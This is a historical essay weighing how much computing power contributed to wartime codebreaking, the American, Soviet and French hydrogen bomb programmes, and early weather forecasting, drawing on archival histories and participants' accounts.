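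A member of the Cambridge audience put the objection to Hinsley. He answered that strict counterfactual history could not take the bomb into account, but that the chances of the Allies using it on Germany were quite high. Leaving it out seems hard to justify, because the bomb project did not depend on Ultra, and the Allies would still have had atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 without it. Hinsley reasonably added that one or two bombs might not have made Germany surrender, since Japan was close to defeat when the Americans bombed it and Germany, in his scenario, would not have been.

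The Eastern Front raises a similar problem. Hinsley's steps lead to a date for the landing in France, but the war would have lasted until then only if the Soviet army had not already won it. In 1992 he listed this possibility and the atomic bomb among the questions that even counterfactual historians could not answer. By 1993 he was giving totals that required an answer to both.

The estimate also depends on what else the Allies would have done without Ultra. Hinsley allowed for the Allies abandoning the Mediterranean, but he gave little attention to the possibility of moving ships and aircraft from the Pacific, which he admitted might have shortened the delay. Anyone who thinks the Allies would have found substitutes for Ultra will estimate a shorter delay than he did, even leaving aside the atomic bomb.

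Hinsley makes a good case that without codebreaking the Normandy landings would have come later, perhaps by a year or more, but a much weaker case that the war would have lasted until 1947 or 1949. Copeland puts deaths in the European war at about seven million a year, so even the low estimate of three months more war would mean about 1.75 million more deaths.

### How much of this belongs to the machines

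All these estimates are for Ultra as a whole. People sometimes repeat them as if they measured the value of Colossus, but Colossus did its first job in February 1944, and most of the events in Hinsley's argument had happened by the middle of 1943.

| Effect | Date | Main ciphers | How the British read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys avoid U-boats | June 1941 – January 1942 | Naval Enigma | Bombes, with captured material |
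| Rommel kept out of Cairo | Summer 1942 | Army and air force Enigma; Italian shipping cipher | Bombes; the Italian cipher was much easier |
| U-boats withdraw from the North Atlantic | December 1942 – May 1943 | Four-rotor naval Enigma | Bombes |
| Allies locate German divisions before Normandy | Early 1944 – June 1944 | Tunny, Enigma, Japanese diplomatic ciphers | Colossus for part of the Tunny work; Bombes |
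| Allies stop two German counter-attacks in Normandy | 10–12 June 1944 | Air force Enigma | Bombes |

The Bombes have a much better claim than Colossus to having changed the war, and they were also scarce machines that only a government could assemble in large numbers. Hinsley said that there were too many Enigma keys, all changing at midnight, for anyone to break regularly by hand. There were also too few Bombes to work on every key, so the British started with the highest-priority keys and often had them by breakfast. But for all except the air force keys, they had to capture German material before the Bombes could break in.

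Colossus deserves part of the credit for the intelligence gathered before the Normandy landings. In March 1944 Bletchley Park broke the Tunny link between Berlin and Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west. By then Colossus was doing most of the machine section's work. The codebreakers usually read Tunny messages five to seven days late, but the messages were still useful because they contained long discussions between headquarters about strengths and intentions.

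The Allies had set limits on how many German divisions the Normandy landing could face, but they had no Ultra intelligence on those divisions until the end of 1943, because German forces in the west were using land lines. By June 1944 they had located 58 divisions and made only two mistakes that mattered. In the second half of May, the Allies learned from Ultra that German reinforcements were moving into Normandy, in time to change their plans for the landings on and behind Utah beach. Hinsley thought that without such intelligence the invasion would have been impracticable or would have failed.

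If he was right, Colossus could have contributed a lot, since a failed landing might have delayed the Allies by a year. But nobody has separated its contribution from that of other sources. Enigma and the reports of Japanese diplomats in Berlin covered some of the same ground, as did agents, the resistance and aerial photographs. The Allies could no longer read the Tunny link to von Rundstedt by the time of the landings. They had no Ultra about the German army in the first 48 hours, and the decrypts that helped them stop the counter-attacks a few days later came from Enigma.

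The second Colossus started work on 1 June 1944, five days before the landings, so the nine machines built after the first could have had almost no effect on the planning. The volume of Ultra grew enormously that summer, but Hinsley thought it was never again as valuable.

### What better computers did after 1945

The British took great care to hide Ultra from Germany. Before they attacked one of Rommel's supply ships, they sent an aircraft or submarine to "discover" it and waited for a sighting report that the enemy could overhear. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. Hinsley believed that if Germany had confirmed its suspicions, it could have made its ciphers safe, though not easily.

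The codebreaking was harder to hide from the Soviet Union, because Cairncross had been passing it decrypts from inside Bletchley Park. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed its ciphers, and American and British codebreakers lost much of the Soviet traffic they had been reading, a loss they came to call "Black Friday".

It happened shortly before their computers got much better. According to Salon (2013), alarm over the Soviet atomic bomb, the Berlin blockade and the Korean War led the US government to let the National Security Agency (NSA) spend tens of millions of dollars on computer research, in the hope of breaking the new Soviet codes. In his official history for the NSA, Burke writes that the agency spent hundreds of millions on research and development over the longer run, and calls the agency arguably the largest single user of advanced computers in the world.

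The NSA's early Cold War record suggests that computing power was not the main limit on codebreaking. Burke found that in the first decades of the Cold War the agency could not repeat Magic, the American success against Japan's diplomatic ciphers, even though it had more computing power than the wartime codebreakers. He writes that the new ciphers made Enigma look like "child's play". His section headings for the 1950s include "Failure upon Failure" and "A Desperate Search for 'Depth'". Depth is the codebreakers' term for messages encrypted with the same key. Reusing a key was the kind of mistake that had exposed Tunny in 1941.

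The NSA still made heavy use of its computers, for traffic analysis (studying who sends messages to whom, when and how often) and for messages that the other side had not encrypted. This required so much sorting and counting that the agency became one of the world's largest data processors. Ferris gives the BBC a similar account of Britain. GCHQ never had the access to Soviet strategic communications that Bletchley Park had to Germany's, but it supplied most of the intelligence on Soviet forces by studying patterns in their signals.

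The NSA could not always buy the machine it needed, even when it had the money. It wanted a general-purpose computer designed for codebreaking, but computer companies did not want to develop a machine for one customer. Burke considers Harvest, the computer the NSA got from IBM, only a partial version of what the agency needed.

Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. Samuel Snyder, who joined the US Army's codebreakers in the 1930s and stayed on at the NSA, wrote several studies of its early computers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The agency declassified his survey of the general-purpose machines, partly for the good publicity. Burke credits Snyder with showing how much the NSA's contracts and purchases helped the American computer industry. But Snyder could not write publicly about what the machines were for, or describe the dozens of special-purpose computers that would have revealed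 the agency's methods and targets. His studies are therefore good evidence of how the industry benefited, but poor evidence of how much the machines helped the codebreakers.

The NSA could have hidden a major success against Soviet ciphers from the public, but Burke is less likely to have missed one, since he had a security clearance and was writing a top secret history for readers who were also cleared. Despite the failures, the agency would probably have learned even less without its computers. But the other side could change its ciphers, and overcoming a change could take far more work than making it. Germany had shut Bletchley Park out of the U-boats' messages for about ten months by adding one rotor to naval Enigma.

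Codebreaking could still be decisive when Britain could break the enemy's ciphers. Ferris credits Bletchley Park with shortening the Second World War by only several months, but he told the BBC that he doubts Britain could have won the Falklands War of 1982 without GCHQ, which was reading Argentine orders within hours.

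## Laboratory archives: ENIAC and the hydrogen bomb

Physicists from Los Alamos, not the Army's ballistics staff, ran the first full problem on ENIAC in December 1945, to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work. *Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick 1998) uses the laboratory's classified archives to trace work on that question from the first proposals in the early 1940s to the first successful test in November 1952. Some of the people involved later blamed a shortage of computers for how long the bomb took, so the case is a good test of how much early access to computers helped.

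### What the physicists needed to know

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb also gets energy from fusing light ones. In 1941 Enrico Fermi asked a fellow physicist, Edward Teller, whether an atomic bomb could set off a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is cheap to extract from water. Teller spent most of the next ten years on this idea, which he and his colleagues called the Super. In principle its power had no limit, because more deuterium would make a bigger explosion.

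The design had problems from the start. Deuterium on its own ignites only at over 400 million degrees, and the atomic bomb would blow the device apart before much of the deuterium could react. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, lowers the ignition temperature. But tritium is extremely rare in nature, and making it meant using the reactors that produced plutonium for atomic bombs. The hot fuel would also lose energy to the light passing through it, a cooling effect that Teller had overlooked in his first estimates.

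It was still unclear whether a reasonable amount of tritium would ignite the deuterium and, if so, whether the burning would spread through the rest of the fuel on its own.

Rough estimates could not answer either question. Carson Mark, who headed the laboratory's Theoretical Division from 1947, explained why in *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (Mark, 1974). The fuel would produce about as much energy as it lost, so a small error in either amount could change the answer. A test explosion might not help, because a failure could mean only that the designers had chosen the wrong dimensions or too little tritium. To show that the Super could work, they had to calculate the whole explosion in detail, including the movement of the fuel, the flow of heat and radiation, and several nuclear reactions that all affected each other.

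Fitzpatrick (1998), in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, reports von Neumann's estimate that this would take 100 human computers four years. Von Neumann seems to have made the estimate in a 1949 letter to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, when he knew the problem much better than in 1945. The laboratory's wartime desk-calculator group of 25 would have needed 16 years. Two months after that letter, von Neumann told Ulam that the computer he was building at Princeton would need 24 to 30 hours.

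### Six weeks on ENIAC

In the spring of 1945 Teller was planning to use punched-card machines at Columbia University, but von Neumann knew of a better machine, ENIAC. The previous summer he had met Herman Goldstine, who helped to direct the ENIAC project, on a railway platform in Maryland. Goldstine told him it would do 333 multiplications a second, and von Neumann was soon visiting it in Philadelphia. He told his colleagues at Los Alamos about it in January 1945, a year before the public heard of it, and later arranged for them to use it. By then the war was over, and the firing tables ENIAC was designed to compute were less urgent.

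The run lasted about six weeks, into January 1946, while ENIAC was still not quite finished. Nicholas Metropolis, Stanley Frankel and Anthony Turkevich wrote the problem as three partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change in space and time, and solved them for different starting temperatures and amounts of tritium. ENIAC could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers in its memory, so the data took up a million punched cards. The team also had to enter thousands of steps by hand with plugs and switches.

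Even a heavily simplified problem used about 95 per cent of ENIAC's control capacity. The team let conditions vary in only one dimension, and they calculated ignition but not the spread of burning. They also left out three effects of radiation:

- the cooling effect that Teller had missed in his first estimates
- the way that radiation already in the fuel reduces further losses
- the heating of cold deuterium by radiation from hot deuterium

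Leaving out the cooling made ignition look easier, but the other two omissions should have made the Super look worse. Mark later judged that the results looked promising chiefly because of what the team had ignored. Teller himself wrote in 1947 that the most serious simplification was a different one, the failure to account for neutrons escaping sideways.

The three men who ran the problem called it an exercise and wrote that much of the time should be "written off to education". But a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 produced a much more confident report, which said that a Super could probably be built and would work. It also said that less than 400 grams of tritium would ignite it. Fitzpatrick found that this figure rested on a minority of the ENIAC runs. Robert Serber, a physicist who attended, told her that he had found the conclusion incredible. He and Teller agreed on more cautious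 wording, but the report he received a couple of months later contained none of the changes.

The first calculation run on the first American electronic computer gave no firm answer, and it may have done some harm. Nobody had a better calculation until 1950, and in late 1949 people at Los Alamos and elsewhere still thought that a very small amount of tritium would probably be enough for a hydrogen bomb.

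### Borrowed machines

Los Alamos had better access to computers than almost anyone, but until 1952 it owned nothing more advanced than punched-card equipment. Its staff travelled to wherever a new machine was nearly ready. Metropolis and Robert Richtmyer went to Washington to take over the National Bureau of Standards' SEAC computer when they heard it was almost finished.

They also used a machine that IBM had put on public display on Madison Avenue in New York. It ran "Hippo", a secret calculation of how an atomic bomb explodes. This was a necessary first step for the Super, because an atomic explosion would set the conditions in which the deuterium had to ignite. Richtmyer began planning Hippo in October 1947 and had it working in New York in February 1950. Meanwhile, a colleague at Los Alamos worked on a simpler version with desk calculators and punched cards, and after two years he had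 got about halfway through the explosion. According to Mark, the New York machine had completed two full problems by June 1950.

Von Neumann was usually too optimistic about when better machines would be ready. In July 1948 he thought that with a little luck Los Alamos could have its own computer by the first half of 1950. The laboratory wanted Metropolis to build it, but the town had so few houses that he could not come until January 1949. He and his team finished the machine, the MANIAC, in the spring of 1952. Housing also limited the number of physicists. The Theoretical Division had 35 senior staff in 1945 and eight at the end of 1946.

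### Following neutrons by chance

In the 1940s atomic bombs had priority over the Super, and ENIAC's next important job for Los Alamos was to simulate them. The Hiroshima bomb had split only about 1 per cent of its uranium, so later bombs could be much more efficient, but uranium was too scarce to use up in experiments.

What happens in such a bomb depends on its neutrons. A neutron may escape, bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by one, or split one and release more neutrons. Physicists could work out the chance of each event for a single neutron, but could not solve the equations for what all the neutrons would do together.

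Ulam thought of a way around this in 1946, while playing solitaire during an illness. The chance of winning is very hard to calculate from the rules, but anyone can estimate it by playing many games and counting the wins. Playing a hundred times as many games makes the estimate only ten times as accurate, which is a good reason to give the job to a machine. If the true chance is about half, 100 games will typically give an answer within 5 percentage points and 10,000 games within half a point.

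Ulam and von Neumann developed this into the Monte Carlo method. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, reconstruct how von Neumann planned to use it for neutrons in March 1947:

1. A punched card holds the position, direction and speed of one neutron at one moment.
2. The machine uses a random number to decide how far the neutron travels before it hits something.
3. If it reaches a different material first, the machine punches a card for it at the boundary.
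4. If it hits a nucleus, another random number decides whether the nucleus absorbs it, deflects it or splits.
5. The machine punches cards for the neutrons that remain, including any new ones, and the operators feed these back in for the next round.

If the number of neutrons keeps growing, a chain reaction is under way.

In ENIAC's earlier problem, the machine did the arithmetic for equations that the physicists had already written down. The first Monte Carlo runs took place in April and May 1948, and for these nobody had an equation for the final result. The physicists gave the machine rules for single neutrons and counted what happened, much as they would have done in an experiment. This let them try out a bomb design without using any uranium.

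A group that included von Neumann and Goldstine had ENIAC converted so that it could follow a list of coded instructions, with loops and branches, instead of being rewired for each problem. Haigh and colleagues describe the Monte Carlo program as the first in this modern style to run on any computer. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, whose formal education in mathematics had ended at boarding school, did much of the work of turning his plan into code.

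Fitzpatrick writes that the spring runs mainly tested the technique, and that the weapons calculations that followed were not complete until November. Some answers looked too high when staff compared them with hand calculations, and Mark complained in early 1949 that ENIAC "has not advanced beyond an experimental stage". Later runs were more useful. They showed that one proposed type of atomic bomb would be very inefficient, and the laboratory dropped it in 1950.

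The method itself did not stay secret. Von Neumann discussed it in August 1946 in a lecture course on computers in Philadelphia, and he and Ulam promoted it to other scientists over the next few years.

### The Super fails on paper

By the end of 1949 Los Alamos had a detailed program for the Super but no machine that could run it. That December, rather than wait for one, Ulam and Cornelius Everett, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, started a much simpler calculation of ignition. They applied the Monte Carlo method by hand, with slide rules and desk calculators.

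The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and on 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. Ulam and Everett were then about halfway through their calculations. They finished by the end of February and found that the tritium they had assumed, in line with Teller's estimates, was not nearly enough.

Josephine Elliott, Françoise Ulam and Joan Houston then did the arithmetic for a second calculation, which assumed several hundred more grams of tritium. The Super still did not ignite in the calculation. In June the physicist Hans Bethe looked over the results and thought it would probably need a kilogram. The government's reactors could make a few hundred grams over a few years if the government gave up making plutonium for atomic bombs, but not several kilograms.

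That summer the von Neumanns, Foster and Cerda Evans, and others checked the result on ENIAC, and it agreed with the hand calculations. They stopped when the laboratory's contract for machine time ran out. Fermi and Ulam turned to the other question, whether the deuterium would keep burning once ignited. Elliott and Miriam Planck worked through four versions by hand, and the burning died out in all four.

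At a meeting of the government's scientific advisers that autumn, Teller argued that the ENIAC calculations were too simple and that a better machine might give better results. Fermi expected a better machine to confirm the failure. Teller's objection was reasonable, because these calculations were also simplified. New measurements had slightly improved the Super's prospects by June 1951, but by then he had a better design to work on.

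### The design that worked

In January 1951 Ulam suggested compressing the fusion fuel strongly. Teller was sceptical, then saw that radiation from the atomic bomb could do the compressing. They issued a secret report on the idea in March. Ulam later recalled that Teller was by then convinced the old design might not work, so the 1950 calculations had probably made him more willing to listen.

The new design also needed a lot of calculation. The physicist John Wheeler set up a group at Princeton to help, but von Neumann's computer there was still not ready, so the group used SEAC. Los Alamos ran other parts of the calculation on the UNIVAC, a commercial computer in Philadelphia, and on the MANIAC as soon as it worked. For part of 1952, all three machines were used almost entirely for this work. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952. The explosion was equivalent to 10.4 million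 tons of TNT and destroyed the Pacific island where it took place.

Mark gives the time needed for a standard implosion calculation, which was about the size of one of the several calculations that a hydrogen bomb required:

| Equipment | Year | Staff time | Time until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 601 punched-card machines | 1945 | 9 months | 3 months |
| IBM 601 punched-card machines | 1947 | 5 months | 2 months |
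| IBM 602 punched-card machines | 1950 | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| MANIAC | 1952 | 2–3 days | 2 days |
| IBM 701 | 1954 | 2–3 days | 1–2 days |

Between 1945 and 1947 the staff nearly halved their work by improving their methods, without any new equipment. With the MANIAC, a designer could change a detail and get the new result the same week.

### Computers or ideas?

In *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, Fitzpatrick calls computing "the bottleneck". She argues that the hydrogen bomb took more than ten years, compared with about three for the atomic bomb, mainly because the physicists did not have enough computing power. Until they could do the calculations for the Super, they could not know whether it would work and had no good way of improving it.

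Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division during the war, and several of his colleagues blamed the lack of a good idea. They said Teller had concentrated so narrowly on the Super that he and others missed the alternatives. Chuck Hansen, a historian of American nuclear weapons, also ranks this cause first, ahead of poor data on fusion reactions and the lack of powerful computers. Fitzpatrick replies that nobody can prove Teller was the main obstacle.

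But in her dissertation, from the same year as the article, she rejects the claim that computing slowed the programme as a whole, partly because the Soviet Union developed its own hydrogen bomb without fast computers. She treats computing as one of several obstacles, along with tritium, the shortage of staff and the priority given to atomic bombs. This view seems closer to the evidence.

The participants' accounts need some caution. In 1953 a congressional committee asked leading scientists how much time the country had lost. Teller said four years and five months, and blamed the lack of effort after the war. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said that the necessary computers had not existed in 1946. Mark wrote his account the following year. He and Bradbury were defending their laboratory against a charge of neglect, which gave them a reason to blame a lack of computers rather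 than a lack of effort. But Mark supports his case with figures. By late 1946, three of his division's eight theoreticians were working mainly on hydrogen bombs, so the work had not stopped.

The dates suggest that the lack of a workable design delayed the hydrogen bomb more than a lack of computers did. A successful test came 22 months after Ulam's suggestion, and the computers that the designers needed became available during that time. Before his suggestion, computers could not have helped with the design because nobody had thought of it.

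A fast machine in 1946 might have exposed the Super's problems early and made Teller look for something else, which is the best argument for the computing explanation. But Ulam and Everett exposed the ignition problem in under three months with slide rules, using a method available since 1947. Los Alamos had stopped its earlier hand calculations at the end of 1947 because Mark and his colleagues had concluded that they would learn much only from a full treatment on a future machine. The promise of better computers may have caused some of the delay by making a rough calculation seem not worth doing.

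Computers mattered much more after Ulam's suggestion. Almost all the calculations for the 1952 test took place between mid-1951 and mid-1952. Mark thought the work could have been done without the new machines but would have taken "many more years". If Ulam had made his suggestion in 1946, computing might well have become the main cause of delay.

Fitzpatrick notes that the new design was also easier to calculate than the Super, and dates the first full computer calculation of the Super to the late 1960s, on CDC 6600s. Mark records earlier runs on the Princeton machine in 1953. Von Neumann had predicted that these would take 24 to 30 hours, but they took three or four months at eight hours a day. They involved about as much arithmetic as Los Alamos had done since 1943, not counting the MANIAC's work.

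The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a full calculation. The program for the Princeton machine was meant to include the effects missing from the 1945 run, but it treated the fuel as a sphere in which conditions varied only with distance from the centre, whereas the Super was a cylinder. Whichever date is right, the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb before anyone could properly calculate the one Teller had first proposed.

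## Comparisons between countries: results reached with less computing

The American hydrogen bomb took 22 months to go from a workable idea to a test, and Los Alamos used three electronic computers on it. Four other countries had tested the same kind of weapon by 1968. If one of them developed it just as quickly with much slower machines, the fastest machines were not essential.

The dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In a two-stage bomb, which Ulam and Teller proposed in 1951, an atomic explosion sets off a separate mass of fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested a simpler, single-stage design in August 1953, and Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, count that as its first hydrogen bomb. The table instead uses the date of the first Soviet two-stage test, 22 November 1955, and takes the other dates from Billaud and Journé.

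| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage test | Years between | Years behind the US | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – | Punched cards, then SEAC, UNIVAC and MANIAC |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 30–40 people with adding machines; Strela computer from 1954 |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4.6 | 4.5 | (dates only) |
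| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 | (dates only) |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 | American machines, including an IBM Stretch |

The British date is the least certain. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, questions the press accounts of that spring's tests. On 1 June, one newspaper described the fireball of the "second" British hydrogen bomb, but the test had taken place only the day before, too late for an eyewitness report to reach print.

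The table includes Britain and China only for their dates, so the comparison of computing covers only the other three programmes. The Chinese date is still informative, because the United States had a trade embargo on China throughout these years, while France could buy American computers. China tested its first atomic bomb more than four years after France, but its hydrogen bomb 14 months before.

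### Forty people and a shouted answer

In early 1948 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, held a seminar on how to predict the power of an atomic explosion. Physicists under Lev Landau had simplified the problem to equations for average conditions inside the bomb. The mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proposed calculating the whole explosion instead, by dividing space and time into small steps and working out each step from the one before. Landau said this would be a scientific feat. On 10 June the government gave Tikhonov a laboratory to do it.

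Samarskii, who studied under Tikhonov and developed most of the methods, describes the work in *Participation of Academician A.A. Samarskii in the Atomic Project* (1996). The sign on the laboratory's building identified it as a small wholesale vegetable depot. The laboratory had no electronic computer and would not get one for six years. Its calculations were done by 30 to 40 human computers, most of them graduates of a Moscow institute for surveying and mapping, who sat in one hall with electric adding machines taken from Germany after the war.

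Samarskii found a way to split a calculation between ten or fifteen people. Each worked on one piece and shouted the result to the neighbour who needed it next. To catch mistakes, the supervisors gave the same task to two people, who were not allowed to talk until they had finished, but this did not always help. According to a biographical chapter on Tikhonov, printed with Samarskii's account, one test disagreed badly with the predictions, which could have led to arrests. An inquiry found that both teams had made the same error, and this saved the managers.

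The group had its first usable results within a year, before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. It started on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, completed a first calculation of the single-stage design in 1951 and worked through a range of variants over the next two years. The power of the 1953 explosion was within 30 per cent of the prediction, which was based entirely on manual arithmetic.

The shortage of machines also led the mathematicians to develop better methods. In 1950 Samarskii worked out that the step-by-step arithmetic should conserve energy and other quantities exactly, as real physics does. Otherwise small errors could act like false sources of energy and ruin the answer. Better methods had saved labour at Los Alamos too.

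The Strela computer began operating in Moscow in 1954. It did 2,000 operations a second and held 1,024 numbers in memory, about fifty times as many as ENIAC. Samarskii writes that with finer steps the errors in the arithmetic soon became smaller than the errors in the physical data, so the group had to calculate the properties of materials. More computing power would have added little until the group had calculated them.

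Fitzpatrick's point that the Soviet Union managed without fast computers holds for the 1953 bomb but not for the two-stage bomb of 1955, for which Samarskii's colleagues ran a long series of calculations on the Strela. The Soviet case therefore supports the weaker claim that a modest electronic computer was enough.

The timing supports this too. Soviet physicists arrived at the two-stage idea in early 1954, about three years after Ulam and Teller, and tested it about three years after the Americans did. The Soviet programme therefore took about as long as the American one to turn the idea into a bomb, and nearly all of the American lead came from having the idea first.

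Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction*, gives calculation a larger role. He joined the Soviet project in 1952 and later wrote its history from the archives. He points out that Klaus Fuchs and von Neumann had already proposed a device at Los Alamos in 1946 that contained a central element of the later design. Goncharov thinks nobody could have developed it with the mathematical modelling of the time, and that both countries needed several years of modelling before the right idea could emerge. He may well be right about the modelling, but Soviet mathematicians did theirs by hand until 1954, so his argument supports the importance of calculation in general and only partly that of machines.

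Goncharov judged that the Soviet Union had matched the United States in hydrogen bombs by 1955. Over the following decades it remained a nuclear superpower without catching up in computers. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) cites a joint study by the two countries' science academies, which found in 1991 that Russian manufacturers could not yet make the equivalent of the 386, a chip then used in ordinary American desktop computers.

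### The computers that France could not buy

France was an American ally, but the United States did not want it to have its own nuclear force. In August 1963, President Kennedy told the French that American help would depend on their nuclear policy and their place in the alliance. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) set out a policy of opposing any new nuclear force not assigned to NATO.

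*Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) describes how the US restricted computer exports to the French atomic energy commission, the CEA. The CEA was interested in the new large machines that Control Data and IBM announced in 1964, the CDC 6000 series and the IBM 360/95. In May 1965 the US government refused an export licence. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that allowed the machines for the CEA's civil side but not for its weapons division. The civil side got a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

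Fowler's letter to Debré cited the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because each party had promised not to help anyone else carry one out. About ten years later, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reviewed this argument for Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. They saw little basis for reading the treaty as a ban on selling computers, and thought the real ground for the refusal was the 1964 policy.

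At the end of 1966 the French government launched Plan Calcul, a national computer programme with its own government office and a new company, CII. Even if the plan was a reply to the American refusal, it addressed a different problem, since its target, according to Mounier-Kuhn, was mid-range machines for business. The most powerful model with a definite specification, the Iris 80, was meant to match the IBM 360/60, which was well below the 360/91 that the CEA bought. Plans for a larger computer stayed very vague.

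The refusal kept the newest machines from one customer, but the rest of France was still free to buy them, and the country went on buying American computers. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. Seven of them were from the CDC 6000 series.

### Machines or a missing idea?

Pierre Billaud, who wrote his history with the researcher Venance Journé, directed the French weapons design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966. He thought his team had several advantages over the Americans of 1948. They knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel they used, and scattered tips and magazine articles had given them a rough idea of the bombs' size and power. They also had powerful American computers, including the IBM Stretch. But they had no idea how to put a working bomb together.

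Scientists inside the laboratory disagreed at the time about whether they needed more computing or new ideas. In June 1965, a month after the licence refusal, the head of the fusion group asked for all of Limeil's computing power to develop a new program, which he said was the only sure way to solve the problem. Some scientists believed that the existing programs were wrong. Billaud refused the request because he thought the difficulty was conceptual and better programs would not remove it, and because the laboratory's other work could not stop. When the group head kept insisting, Billaud replaced him.

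Billaud blames the government for much of the delay. The defence ministry would not pay for hydrogen bomb research, because it wanted simpler weapons quickly and was worried about the cost. In July 1962 de Gaulle seemed willing to wait until 1970 for a test. By January 1966 he had realised that China might have a hydrogen bomb before France, and he demanded a test by 1968. The ministry still did not fund it. The minister responsible threatened to dismiss the head of the weapons division, and Billaud lost his post at Limeil that spring.

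The idea came in April 1967, when the engineer Michel Carayol wrote a short note describing a design equivalent to Ulam and Teller's. Computers had some part in this. His colleague Joseph Crozier had noticed an effect he could not explain in the output of some calculations, which were run on a machine the laboratory already had. Another colleague, Bernard Lemaire, worked out the cause, and Carayol saw how to use the effect.

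Then almost nothing happened for five months. Carayol's superior thought the design would work but carried on with his own. Billaud saw the note and reacted coolly, which he says he greatly regrets. In early September a meeting of about twenty specialists added Carayol's design to the next year's tests, alongside two others that had no chance of performing well. Two weeks later a brief message from William Cook, a former head of British hydrogen bomb research, reached the French through their embassy in London and confirmed that Carayol was right. Billaud estimates that this saved one or two months. The test took place on 24 August 1968.

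Billaud has a personal stake in the story. He lost his job over the delay, and he is bitter about a colleague who later took the credit. But he does not list the American refusal among the causes, even though it would have given him a good excuse. The dates also support his account. The first CDC 6600 reached the civil side of the CEA six months after Carayol's note, so the idea came before any time the weapons designers might have borrowed on the machine.

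The Soviet comparison also shows that a country that knew what to build did not need a machine as fast as the CDC 6600. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) lists the CDC 6600 at about three million operations a second, roughly 1,500 times the speed of the Strela. A faster computer might have produced Crozier's odd result sooner by letting Limeil try more designs, but Limeil was spending much of its effort on the wrong designs and would have run those on a faster machine too.

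The time from idea to test varied less than the machines did:

| Programme | Workable idea | First two-stage test | Months between | Main computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1951 | November 1952 | 22 | SEAC, UNIVAC, MANIAC |
| Soviet Union | Early 1954 | November 1955 | About 21 | Strela |
| France | April 1967 | August 1968 | 16 | American machines, including the Stretch |

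France was about five months quicker than the other two programmes, even with five months of neglect. Its test came less than a year after the September meeting. Better computers may explain some of that speed, although the French also had published information and a British hint. None of the three programmes succeeded with adding machines alone, so there may have been a minimum level of computing power required. Above that level, faster computers seem to have saved months, whereas France had lost years because it lacked an idea.

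The American government eventually took a similar view of its own policy. In 1976 the French weapons division wanted a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600. Kissinger advised in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that a refusal might slow French progress somewhat but would not prevent it. The French could try to use several less advanced American computers they already owned instead. He recommended making an exception to the 1964 policy in a way that would win some goodwill from the French president.

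### What five bombs cannot settle

The later programmes drew on the first. Fuchs, a Soviet spy, passed on information about American hydrogen bomb work in 1945 and again in 1948. The 1948 information prompted Moscow to set up the group of physicists whose work led to the Soviet bomb. Goncharov says that they found the two-stage design themselves, but they had known for years what the Americans were trying. Any calculations that Fuchs's reports saved them had, in effect, been done on American equipment.

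After 1952, even a country without spies knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Los Alamos had spent much of its computing on that question, and later countries could skip it. The computing that was enough for the Soviet Union or France may therefore be less than the United States needed to go first. But this knowledge helped less than one might expect, since the French had it for fifteen years and still had to find the design.

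China and France differed in their priorities at least as much as in their computers. According to Billaud and Journé, China worked hard on the hydrogen bomb from the start of its nuclear programme, while French ministers refused to fund one. That alone could explain why China finished first. *Brainpower Matters*, a 2019 blog post, instead credits each country's bomb to one or two inventors, naming Yu Min for China. It is a slight source, and its list of inventors leaves out how much calculation each of them relied on.

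The table also has only five cases, all of them successes, so it would leave out any country that gave up for lack of computers.

### Weather forecasts: the same idea, different machines

Weather forecasting avoids some of these problems because the basic idea was public. Numerical weather prediction means calculating tomorrow's weather from today's with the equations of physics. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann published the first computer forecasts, made on ENIAC over 33 days and nights, and every weather service could read how they had done it. The forecasts were surprisingly accurate, though a 24-hour forecast took 24 hours to produce.

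Yang compares what five countries did next. He names three things that decided how quickly they moved: computing, institutions and talent.

| Country | First computer for forecasting | First operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | BESK, 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | IBM 701, 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | IBM 704, 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | Bendix G-20, 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | Ferranti Meteor, 1959 | 1965 |

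In four of the five countries, the forecasts began in the year the computer arrived. The link between getting a computer and getting results was much closer than in the weapons programmes, probably because forecasts have a deadline. Samarskii's human computers could spend months on the calculations for a bomb because the answer would still be useful when they finished. A weather service has to produce a new forecast every day, and each one is useful only if it is finished before the weather it predicts.

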